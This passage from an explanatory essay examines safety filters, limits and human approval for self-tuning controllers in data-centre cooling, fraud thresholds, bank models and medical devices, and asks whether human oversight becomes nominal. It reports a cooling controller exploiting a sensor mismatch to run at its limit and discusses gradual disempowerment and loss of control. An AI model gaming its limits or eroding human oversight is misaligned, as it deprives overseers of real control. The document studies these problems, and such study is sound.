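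Defenders reply that engineers can plan for such errors. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, extended the theory to systems that don't behave exactly as the equations predict. Wabersich and colleagues guarantee that their filter keeps a system within its limits if disturbances stay within a known bound. In the server room, planning for a heat gain of up to 3 would mean setting u to 125 instead of 75. This keeps the room safe but uses two-thirds more cooling, and somebody still has to decide that 3 is the worst case.

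The equipment may also be too weak to carry out the correction. Suppose u can't exceed 80. The filter can apply 75 in the first step, but from 26.5°C the next step requires 87.5, so no available action satisfies the condition. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives ways to rule out such conflicts in advance for some systems. The standard filter also minimises only the present correction, without accounting for how the current action affects the corrections needed later (*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, 2026).

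### Cooling data centres and buildings

Some of the best-known practical tests of this approach have been in cooling. In 2016, DeepMind described software that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. One group of neural networks predicted energy efficiency, and two others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to keep the recommendations within operating limits. DeepMind reported that the software cut cooling energy by 40% in a live test. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), later researchers criticised that figure because it lacked peer review and others couldn't reproduce it.

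Operators found carrying out the recommendations too much effort and asked whether the software could act by itself. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the system that followed. Every five minutes, it looked for the settings that would use the least energy, discarded those it had low confidence in, and checked the rest against the operators' list of limits. The data centre's local control system then checked the instructions against its own limits. Operators could switch off AI control at any time, and the older rules would take over, much as in Simplex.

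The improvement over past performance grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao kept the system within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for safety and reliability.

The later trials in commercial buildings are more informative because they included a comparison at the same site. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of BCOOLER, a control system, on a university's cooling plant and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, software learns from experience which actions earn the most reward, which in this case meant using the least energy. BCOOLER and the existing rule-based controller ran the equipment on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand, and found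 energy savings of about 9% and 13%.

BCOOLER had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. Every five minutes, it generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the action limits. Neural networks predicted how each combination would affect the sensor readings, and BCOOLER discarded any whose predicted readings came too close to a limit, given the uncertainty in the prediction. It usually chose the remaining option with the lowest expected energy use, but 5% of the time it tried a promising option whose effects were less certain.

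The software automatically gave up control if it broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or failed to find a permitted action. A person then had to flip a switch to let it resume. BCOOLER stayed within the sensor limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did.

These two trials were short and, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, don't amount to a lasting rollout. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have since reported 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre, in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained their controller on past records and reported that it saved 14–21% without breaking any safety or operating limit. Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) also favours training away from the live equipment, because a controller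 that learns while running the cooling could let servers overheat.

Recent designs combine several safeguards. The system in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests each proposed action in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the data centre kept up to date with live sensor data. The software replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, and an expert can review the resulting action before it takes effect. In tests on the twin, the system saved up to 4.09% of energy and kept the air entering the servers between 18 and 27°C throughout. Because both results were measured on the twin, they can't show what happens when the twin is wrong.

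A designer can treat safety as a goal, by subtracting a penalty from the objective whenever the room gets too hot, or as a limit, by correcting unsafe actions after the system chooses them. In *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a system that first imitated existing practice and then had its actions corrected produced far fewer temperature violations than one that relied on penalties, and it still saved substantial power. The imitation may account for part of the difference, but the result still suggests that a separate check is a stronger safeguard than a well-chosen objective.

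Operators remain cautious. Zhang and colleagues cite an industry survey in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

### Who revises the limits

The limits in these trials were fixed for the software, but people could change them. BCOOLER's engineers drew up the limits with Trane, which supplied the existing controls, and the building managers, who had never had to express them so precisely. During the trials, some limits conflicted, leaving the software with no permitted action. Others barred BCOOLER from actions the old controller was taking, so the engineers and Trane relaxed them. Gamble and Gao also expected to expand their system's boundaries as the technology matured.

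People are more likely to notice a limit that is too tight than one that is too loose. A tight limit wastes energy every day or stops the software, while a loose one may cause no trouble for years. An organisation that revises its limits only when somebody complains will probably loosen them over time.

Defenders can answer that people made each of these changes, with specialist advice, and that some of the original limits were mistakes. People can also supervise occasional changes to 83 limits much more easily than a new set of actions every five minutes. Leaving limits alone has its own risks. In 2025, an automatically generated file outgrew a fixed size limit at the internet company Cloudflare and caused a widespread outage. The defenders' answer is convincing if someone who doesn't gain from a looser limit has to agree to the change.

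### Harms that no limit names

Luo and colleagues found that a manager could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but couldn't list every unacceptable situation in advance. In the water tank example, a shield without the rule that protects the valve from wear would let the learner open and close the valve every second. BCOOLER needed a similar rule to stop it from switching its chillers, the large cooling machines, on and off more than once every two hours. Without such a rule, an optimiser will switch equipment this often whenever doing so saves energy, although an experienced engineer would know to avoid it.

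The same gap exists outside engineering. A 2% floor on a card issuer's fraud cut-off protects many honest customers, but the remaining wrong declines can still fall mostly on people who are travelling.

A partial remedy is to keep the controller close to familiar conditions. Gamble and Gao's narrow operating range and rejection of low-confidence actions both do this, and can prevent harms that nobody thought to list. But some of the best improvements are unfamiliar. One of Google's operators was amazed that the software had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which saved energy. A stricter filter might have blocked that strategy along with dangerous ones.

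### Operating at the edge

When moving towards a limit saves money, a good tuner tends to settle at or near it. BCOOLER did this with chilled-water temperature, which had an upper limit of 45°F (about 7°C). In some cases, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor used to check compliance, so setting the chiller to 45°F produced water that measured 43°F on the main one. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F.

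Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it did stay within the limit. But the tuner used up an unplanned two-degree margin that the mismatch between the sensors had provided. If the main sensor later drifted and read 2°F too low, the water would be at 47°F while the system appeared to comply. The same paper documents sensor drift at the site.

People can build the slack they want into the limit, for example by setting it at 43°F if the water ought to stay at 43°F. BCOOLER also kept a distance from its limits that grew with the uncertainty of its predictions. Both approaches are sensible, but building slack into the limit requires people to know how much slack the old way of working contained, and they may find out only after the tuner has removed it. A smaller g in a barrier function doesn't solve this problem, because it slows the approach to the limit but still lets the system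 reach it.

### Limits that are themselves learned

Some limits are hard to write as a formula. For such cases, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) trains the safety filter from data, partly because a valid barrier function is hard to construct. Training the filter extends the method to new problems, but people can no longer check the limit by reading it.

BCOOLER's safety layer already had a learned element. People wrote the bounds on the 24 sensor readings, but neural networks predicted whether an action would break them, and the engineers retrained those networks every day on the latest data. The set of actions that the software classified as safe could therefore change from day to day, even though the 45°F limit did not. The same model also predicted energy use, so bad data could make an action appear to be safer and use less energy than it really did.

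Defenders would put an exact check behind the learned one. Wabersich and colleagues offer a learned approximation that makes their filter faster, but their formal guarantee applies only to the exact version. BCOOLER's 59 action limits, one of which kept each chiller's temperature setting between 40 and 52°F, also held regardless of what the networks predicted. Exact checks work best on settings a controller chooses directly. Whether a building stays comfortable two hours later depends on the weather, the equipment and the people inside, so any limit on that outcome has to rely on a prediction.

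## The case for human approval of every material change

In the building-cooling trials, people set and sometimes revised the limits, and the software chose every setting within them. Many regulators, along with the specialists who check models for banks, think a tuner may calculate and recommend a new threshold, but a named person should have to accept any material change before it takes effect. That person should understand the change, have the power to refuse it, and answer for it afterwards.

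When changes take effect only after approval, an approver can catch a tuner's mistake before it reaches a customer. The approver may also know something that the tuner's data leave out, such as a sale that a shop has planned for Friday. New York's rule requires directors or a senior officer to certify a bank's monitoring, and they have better grounds for doing so if somebody at the bank agreed to the settings. A limit on the tuner's outputs achieves little of this. With a floor of 2%, a card issuer's fraud cut-off could move from 9% to 3% overnight without anyone considering whether it should.

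### What makes a change material

No organisation can have a person approve every change, so this view needs a test for which changes are material. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US agencies issued in April 2026, a model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much of the bank's business its output affects. By that test, moving a fraud cut-off from 5% to 4.5% could be immaterial for a gift card that sells 200 times a day but material for an issuer that handles two million payments.

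European regulators of margin models look more at the kind of change. When two firms trade a derivative directly, without a clearing house between them, each may have to give the other initial margin, which is collateral against the losses that a default could cause. A model calculates the amount. Under EMIR 3, an EU law of 2024, firms must get authorisation from their regulator before "using, or adopting a change to" such a model. The law doesn't define a change, so the European Banking Authority (EBA) proposed a definition in its *Draft Guidelines on the authorisation of initial margin models* (2026). An update would need approval at least if it

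- fundamentally altered the model's design, assumptions or coverage of risk,
- extended the model to an entirely new asset class or type of risk, or removed one, or
- fundamentally changed how the firm governs the model, for example by handing its validation to staff who had never been involved in it.

"A mere recalibration of existing risk weights" would not count, provided the firm used a method that its regulator had already authorised. The EBA therefore wants firms to seek approval for a new tuning rule, but not for new numbers that the old rule produces. Those numbers can still greatly change how much collateral a firm needs. If a recalibration raises a risk weight by 50%, a firm whose position depends on that one risk will need roughly 50% more collateral.

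ISDA, the derivatives industry's association, disputes the third item on the EBA's list. ISDA publishes the Standard Initial Margin Model (SIMM), the most widely used model of this kind. In its *Response to consultation on Guidelines on the authorisation of initial margin models* (2026), it argued that a firm's internal reorganisation doesn't affect how the model works and so shouldn't need approval. The EBA reasons that auditors and validators should be among the first to notice a model's weaknesses, and that a major transfer of their duties could leave them without the knowledge to challenge its users. The EBA has the better argument. If approval is valuable because competent people check each change, replacing those people matters even when the model stays the same.

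Small changes can also add up. A tuner that raises a threshold by 1% a day will have raised it by 35% after thirty days, although no single step looks important. The EBA's draft would partly address this by requiring a firm that applies for approval of a change to list the smaller updates it has made since its last authorisation. But the regulator would see the list only when the firm next applied. For a self-adjusting threshold, it would be safer to compare each new value with the last one a person approved than with the previous day's.

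### From a proposal to a signature

Suppose an automated tuner at a card issuer proposes lowering the fraud cut-off from 5% to 4%. A cautious issuer would take the proposal through several steps.

1. Developers test the new cut-off on past payments that the tuner did not learn from, preferably from a later period. They count how many payments it would have refused that the old one approved, and how many of those proved fraudulent.
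2. The new cut-off runs in shadow. The software applies it to live payments and records the results, but only the old cut-off decides what happens to them.
3. The issuer uses the new cut-off for a small share of payments, perhaps 2%, and compares those customers with the rest. Until this step, staff can't see how wrongly refused customers react.
4. A validator who didn't develop the change looks for errors and for situations that the tests missed.
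5. The person who answers for fraud losses and wrong declines accepts the change, refuses it or asks for more tests.

The Federal Reserve's guidance concentrates on testing, validation and what it calls "effective challenge". It doesn't mention shadow running or limited release, though both are common in software engineering. A validator needs expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed, because finding a fault does little good if the release goes ahead anyway. A bank generally validates a model before first using it. If the need is urgent, the bank can start earlier, with controls such as limits on the model's use or closer monitoring.

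Two weeks in shadow and two weeks of limited release take 28 days. By then, a tuner that runs every night would have proposed another 28 cut-offs, and fraudsters may have changed their methods. The full sequence is therefore much better suited to testing a new tuning rule than to testing each cut-off the rule produces.

### Wise's tool for approving thresholds

The money-transfer company Wise has a quicker way for its staff to approve the fraud thresholds themselves. It wants different thresholds for different groups of customers because their risks and legal requirements vary. With 20 groups and 400 possible thresholds for each, there are 400^20 combinations, or about 10^52. Wise's *Human-in-the-Loop Threshold Management System for Machine Learning Models* describes Threshold UI, a tool that searches these combinations.

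Staff who know the business but needn't be technical first choose an objective, such as the lowest overall cost. They then enter constraints, such as a daily limit on suspensions across all customers and a minimum share of fraud caught in a high-risk group. An optimiser calculates the best thresholds within these constraints. Staff can try other constraints, compare the results with the existing thresholds group by group, and put the set they prefer into use with one click. According to Wise, this has cut the time to refresh a model from hours or days to minutes. The tool also records every run.

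A product manager can judge whether stopping more fraud is worth suspending 300 more transfers a day, and Threshold UI presents the decision to her in those terms. She can't check whether the optimiser found the best of 10^52 combinations, but she doesn't need to. However, Wise describes no shadow period or limited release between the comparison and her approval. It also gives no figures on how often staff reject the optimiser's proposals, so it is hard to tell how much judgement they exercise.

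### How much reviewing people can do

A manager can look through 20 groups in one sitting. But if a tuner sets thresholds for 1,000 segments every day and a person spends five minutes on each, the review takes about 83 hours a day. If one person can do six hours of careful reviewing a day, the company needs 14 reviewers. If the tuner ran every five minutes, as the cooling software did, it would produce 288 sets of thresholds a day. Reviewing them would take 24,000 hours, which would require 4,000 reviewers.

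Approving all 1,000 changes as a batch, based on their combined effect, would reduce the work but could hide harm to a small group. For example, wrong declines could fall by 2% overall while tripling among customers who send money to one particular country.

A reviewer could instead check a random sample of 50 changes, which would take just over four hours. If 100 of the 1,000 changes are bad, the chance that the sample includes at least one is more than 99%. If only 10 are bad, the chance is about 40%. Sampling is a reasonable way to detect widespread errors by the tuner, but it leaves 950 changes that nobody has approved individually.

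Reviewing only the largest changes takes the same four hours if 5% of segments qualify, and probably directs attention to the riskiest ones. The definition of materiality then matters a lot, because nobody reviews a change that falls below it. The remaining option is to approve in advance a plan that sets how far the thresholds may move and which tests each new value must pass.

### Supervisors with too many changes to approve

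European banking supervisors have run into the same shortage of time. Large banks can use their own credit risk models to calculate how much capital they need, but they have had to get approval before making material changes to those models. The EBA acknowledged in its *Final Report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026) that the number of these changes had strained supervisors' resources, and that the approval process had caused "undue delays" and held up improvements to the models.

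The EBA responded by counting fewer changes as material. Under its final draft, most changes will need approval only if their measured effect exceeds a threshold, but complete redesigns will always need it, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA final draft RTS on changes to the internal ratings based approach* (2026).

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, also changed when it assesses changes to banks' capital risk models. Zawya's *ECB to speed up approval of banks' capital risk model changes* reports that the old procedure could force banks to run old and new models in parallel for long periods. Under the new procedure, which the ECB set to begin on 1 October 2026, a bank can introduce a material change shortly after applying. The ECB (2026) describes this as a shift from assessing changes beforehand to assessing them afterwards.

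According to KPMG's *IRB model changes*, the faster route depends on credible confirmation from the bank's own internal controls. Much of the advance checking therefore moves inside the bank. That is a weaker safeguard because the people who check the change work for the bank, which can hold less capital if the changed model estimates less risk.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has tried to keep outside approval without reviewing every update. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes when it first applies to sell an AI-enabled device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA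 has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again for each one. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) notes that the guidance also covers when a change still requires a new submission.

Suppose hospital software warns nurses when a patient's predicted risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, reaches 20%. A plan might let the manufacturer move that threshold between 15% and 25%, as long as the new value still catches 90% of the cases in a fixed set of 5,000 patient records and causes no more than ten false alarms per ward per day. The manufacturer could then move the threshold to 18% if that value passed both tests, but the plan wouldn't cover a move to 12%, however well it performed. The FDA's reviewers could spend weeks on the range and the tests without ever reviewing the choice of 18%.

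The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to the systems it classes as high-risk. A provider must show through a "conformity assessment" that such a system meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after its release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

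The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan itself, whereas the AI Act lets the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems carry out their own assessments. In those cases, the company that wants the changes also approves them in advance. The Act's high-risk category for credit scoring also excludes software that detects financial fraud, so these rules would probably not apply to the threshold that blocked the $80 payment.

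| Rules | What needs approval or assessment | What can change without a new one | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMIR 3, margin models | First use of a model, and later "changes" | Recalibration by an authorised method, under the EBA's draft | Firms must apply, but the EBA's indicative dates for its guidelines run from January 2028 to January 2029 |
| FDA, AI-enabled devices | The device, together with any change plan | Changes that the plan covers | Final guidance in place, current version dated August 2025 |
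| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system before release, and substantial modifications | Changes that the provider determined in the first assessment | Applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products |
| US bank guidance | No outside approval, and the bank decides how much validation a model needs | Whatever the bank's own policy allows | Issued in April 2026, not enforceable |

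Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the EU postponed the AI Act's deadlines in July 2026 because the technical standards were not ready. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date can largely avoid the new obligations until their design changes significantly. That gives their providers a reason to describe later changes as minor.

EMIR 3 is the strictest of the four, because a regulator has to agree before a firm adopts a change. Regulators have six months to decide on a new model and three to decide on a change. Previously, firms that used SIMM certified their own compliance, according to BNP Paribas' *The clock is ticking*. The EBA now validates SIMM centrally, while each firm's regulator checks how the firm uses the model. The EBA planned its first decision for the end of 2026. Its *Consultation on Guidelines on the authorisation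 of initial margin models* (2026) closed in June with three published responses, and no final version seems to have followed. The EBA has told regulators that, until the detailed rules apply, they should not prioritise supervisory or enforcement action connected with processing applications.

US banks have much more freedom. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, explains that the April guidance replaced the agencies' 2011 guidance and that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the new guidance. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, AI agents, simple calculations, and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. It might therefore not cover a fraud threshold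 that someone set by hand, but it would probably cover a statistical tuner that replaced that person.

### Whether approval becomes a formality

Critics expect approval to become routine. Someone who has accepted several hundred sound proposals will tend to assume the next one is sound too, and will spend less time on it. If refusing requires a written explanation and accepting takes one click, most people will accept. A signature is then poor evidence that anyone thought about the change.

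ISDA's response to the EBA shows how this can happen even before anyone gets tired. ISDA argued that pension funds and endowments often can't validate a margin model because they rely on investment managers to use it for them. It proposed that such funds only have to attest that the necessary permissions are in place. It added that no user can change SIMM on its own. A pension fund would therefore be signing for a model that it can neither check nor change. ISDA represents firms that would have to do the paperwork, so it has a motive to stress the burden, but its account of the funds' position is plausible. The EBA's central validation helps, since specialists examine the model once for the whole EU, but it also means that the fund's own signature adds very little.

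People who favour human approval can reply that the problem is asking for too many approvals. Suppose five people spend two days each quarter deciding how far the thresholds for 1,000 segments may move and what tests they must pass. At six hours a day, that takes 60 hours a quarter, less than the 83 hours that individual approval would take every day. They would also have time to discuss who bears the loss from a wrong decline, which nobody can do properly in five minutes. For decisions that still need individual approval, an organisation can test its reviewers by adding a few deliberately bad proposals and counting how many they reject.

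The reply is persuasive as long as the plan is narrow enough to rule out some changes. If a plan lets a fraud cut-off move between 1% and 50% and sets an easy test, approving it amounts to giving up control. With a sensible range, this view is close to the case for fixed limits. But a tuner inside a fixed limit can adopt any value within that limit, while a plan also requires each new value to pass tests that a person chose.

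Those tests can go out of date. The hospital's current patients may come to differ from those in the sepsis example's 5,000 records, and a threshold could keep passing on the old records while missing new cases. An expiry date on the plan would make people review it even if every test was still passing.

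## The case that human control becomes nominal

Reviewing a change plan every quarter helps only if the reviewers can still tell a good plan from a bad one. Sceptics doubt that they can for long, because the people in charge of a self-tuning system keep their job titles, dashboards and an off switch but lose the practice that good judgement depends on. Sceptics also argue that these people have only a handful of options for steering thousands of changing settings, that they take the blame for results they could hardly influence, and that a company that gives them more to do loses business to one that doesn't. These arguments are separate, so a good answer to one doesn't answer the other three.

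### Supervisors who no longer practise

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants, observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is usually watching the system and taking over when it fails. Both jobs need skills that operators used to acquire by running the plant themselves. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After watching for a long time, the expert performs like a novice, and she takes over only when something has gone wrong and the work is harder than usual.

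Knowledge fades too. Bainbridge thought people come to understand a process only by acting on it and seeing the results. A configurer who once set fraud cut-offs by hand may remember the complaints that followed a bad one, but a successor who has only watched the tuner cannot. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators. If so, oversight could work well for years and then fail when the people who once did the work by hand retire.

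Monitoring is also difficult to sustain. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making staff keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

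Bainbridge's most serious objection applies directly to meta-level oversight. A company automates a decision because a computer can make it faster and take more into account. Nobody can check such decisions as they happen, so the supervisor can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear whose answer it should accept when the supervisor and the computer disagree.

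Some evidence of fading skill comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using software that spots growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared only procedures done without the software, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients could explain some or all of the fall.

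Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or time on a simulator if that was impractical. A fraud team could get similar practice by setting the cut-off for one small group of customers by hand. She also warned that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get little practice on the job.

One answer to Bainbridge's "impossible task" is that people can often judge a result without being able to produce a better one. The managers in the building-cooling trials couldn't have calculated the best chiller settings, but they knew when a building was too warm. The objection is much stronger where results are slow or invisible, as when a bank declines honest customers' payments.

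### What overseers catch

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. All of them assume that people can reliably correct an algorithm, and Green concluded that most research contradicts this. For example, police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as the matches actually were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but frequently to detain defendants whom the algorithm would have released. Explaining an algorithm's reasoning can make oversight worse by increasing people's trust in wrong advice.

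Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested human oversight on 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany, who made lending and hiring decisions with advice from either an AI system programmed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow either one's advice, and EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, so for gender, at least, the system's designers had an influence that the people checking its advice lacked.

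Other studies found that some human overseers improved on an algorithm's recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a group of judges who did so. Researchers could predict these judges' decisions more accurately after adding facts from the case reports, such as homelessness or aggravating circumstances, so the judges were probably using information that the algorithm lacked. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), their judgement narrowed the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced to 9%.

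Most of this research is about people who review single decisions, which is also how Green defines oversight. He would move control to a higher level. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and win approval after a public review. His critique is therefore a strong argument against relying on a clerk to catch a wrongly declined $80 payment, but a much weaker one against letting people choose objectives and limits. Evidence about control at that higher level is scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on oversight consists largely of artificial checking exercises and conceptual arguments.

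### A dial with three positions

Sceptics also have a mathematical argument, the law of requisite variety. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), an early textbook on control in machines and living things, presents regulation as a game played on a table. Each row is a disturbance, each column is a response open to the regulator, and each cell gives the outcome. Suppose that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so that a fixed response never gives the same result for two disturbances. To keep the outcome constant, the regulator has to move to a new column for every new row. With three columns, it runs out after three rows, and the fourth row must bring a different outcome. In general,

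number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses.

A manager might have a single dial with three positions, like Stripe's three risk settings, to control a system with thousands of changing parameters. If 9,000 different situations can push losses off target and each needs its own response, the dial can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 3,000 (9,000 / 3), and she wants only one. Ashby applied this law, the law of requisite variety, to Hitler, whose power to regulate Germany he put at "just 1 man-power".

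A regulator is also limited by when it acts. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses Ashby's law to argue against relying on a one-off audit of AI agents, because the agents keep finding new ways to behave afterwards. The paper presents this as an application of the law, not a proof.

But the law applies to the whole regulator, including the tuner, as Ashby himself pointed out. A man whose equipment is at risk from a mains voltage that fluctuates hundreds of times a second can't correct it by hand, but he can choose a voltage stabiliser from a catalogue of three, and that one choice deals with a year of fluctuations. Similarly, twenty men can't keep 2,000 rooms at the right temperature by working the controls, but they may manage it by maintaining 2,000 air-conditioners. Whoever sets the target of a perfect regulator has, in Ashby's words, "complete control over the output".

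The right three positions can therefore be enough. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them.

Part of the sceptics' argument survives this reply. No tuner is a perfect regulator, so the mechanics still need a thermometer in every room and enough time to visit the rooms that go wrong. A person with a three-position dial can also choose among only three policies, even if the tuner is capable of thousands. A merchant who wants to maximise revenue without stranding travellers can't ask for that by choosing "maximise revenue", just as an iLet user can't ask for a glucose target of 100.

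### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

In 1979, a valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor lost cooling water. The control room had no direct display of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The trouble had started with a blocked pipe. The plant's managers had known about it for weeks but had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it.

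A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car alerted its safety driver 0.2 seconds before the collision. Nobody can stop a car in that time, though the driver may have been looking at her phone and so may share some blame. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against her.

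If an automated tuner chose a bank's alert thresholds, the officer who certifies them could end up in a similar position. Green sees the same pattern in government, where agency leaders and software companies can take credit for an algorithm's successes and blame front-line staff for its failures.

Misplaced blame is unjust, but it doesn't prove that nobody was in control. The managers at Three Mile Island could have shut down the reactor, and Uber's engineers could have left the automatic braking on. Control had moved to people further from the accident, and such people are sometimes blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and investigators traced the fault to its software, not to the technicians. Elish points out that these accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned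 fault to the manufacturer. A badly chosen threshold also tends to cause harm slowly, which gives investigators time to find out who was responsible, provided the company has kept adequate records.

### Competition against human oversight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. Each organisation would hand a little more work to AI because doing so made sense at the time.

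Suppose one card issuer employs the 14 reviewers it needs to check 1,000 threshold changes a day. Its rival lets its tuner run unchecked, saves 14 salaries and responds to new kinds of fraud overnight. If the rival's losses are no higher, it can charge lower fees and win customers. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". They also expect firms to stop investing in skills they plan to automate. The expertise that Bainbridge wanted to preserve could then disappear before a firm starts using a tuner.

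Organisations have always delegated their settings. Bank directors rarely chose a fraud cut-off themselves, and even Google's engineers seldom revisited the memory limits they controlled. But Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve human interests partly because people vote and shop, and partly because institutions can't function without human workers. An analyst told to reduce fraud losses would probably object before blocking every customer from a poor district, even if no rule forbade it. If a tuner replaces her, the company loses that objection unless somebody has written it down as a limit.

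Regulators can remove the competitive advantage by imposing the same duty on every firm, as EMIR 3 does for changes to margin models. Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies will use their growing wealth to weaken such rules. European banking supervisors reduced advance approval in 2026, as the theory predicts, but they did so because they were overstretched.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. That objection matters much less for threshold tuning, which existing software already does, than for predictions about whole societies. A more useful objection is that firms can also lose out to competitors by delegating too much. One large failure may cost the second card issuer far more than 14 salaries, although a firm may run for years before it finds out.

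### How to tell whether control is nominal

While the EU was still drafting its AI Act, The Parliament Magazine published a call for mandatory tests of whether human oversight works. An organisation could test its own overseers by checking whether they ever reverse anything, whether they can predict what their controls will do, and whether outcomes would change without them.

An overseer who never reverses a proposal looks suspicious, but may have accepted 500 in a row because all 500 were good. Frequent reversals don't prove much either. Someone who refuses 10% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones isn't telling them apart, much like the professionals who followed fair and discriminatory advice equally often. Planting bad proposals is therefore a fair test only if the organisation also counts how many good ones the overseer refuses. An overseer who refuses 60% of the bad proposals and 5%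 of the good ones has real but imperfect control.

Before a manager changes the setting from "balance" to "maximise revenue", she can write down how many more payments she expects the system to approve and how many more frauds she expects it to miss. After twenty changes, the company can compare her forecasts with the results. If her forecasts are no better than a guess that nothing will change, she can operate the control but doesn't know what it does. Trying settings on past payments would let her practise forecasting and would also measure her accuracy.

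The most direct test is to let a random half of the tuner's proposals bypass the overseer. If fraud losses, wrong declines and complaints are the same in both halves, her approval is probably making no difference. But a short trial can underrate an overseer who matters mainly in rare emergencies. If emergencies arise at random, once a year on average, a three-month trial has about a 78% chance of containing none. The company would have to use drills to test how she responds to them.

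The same organisation can pass at one level and fail at another. A pension fund that signs for a margin model it can neither check nor change would probably fail every test. The Google engineers who set Autopilot's penalties would probably do well because they checked the effects in simulation, even though they no longer chose individual memory limits.

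## Does choosing the objective determine the policy? Pricing and advertising

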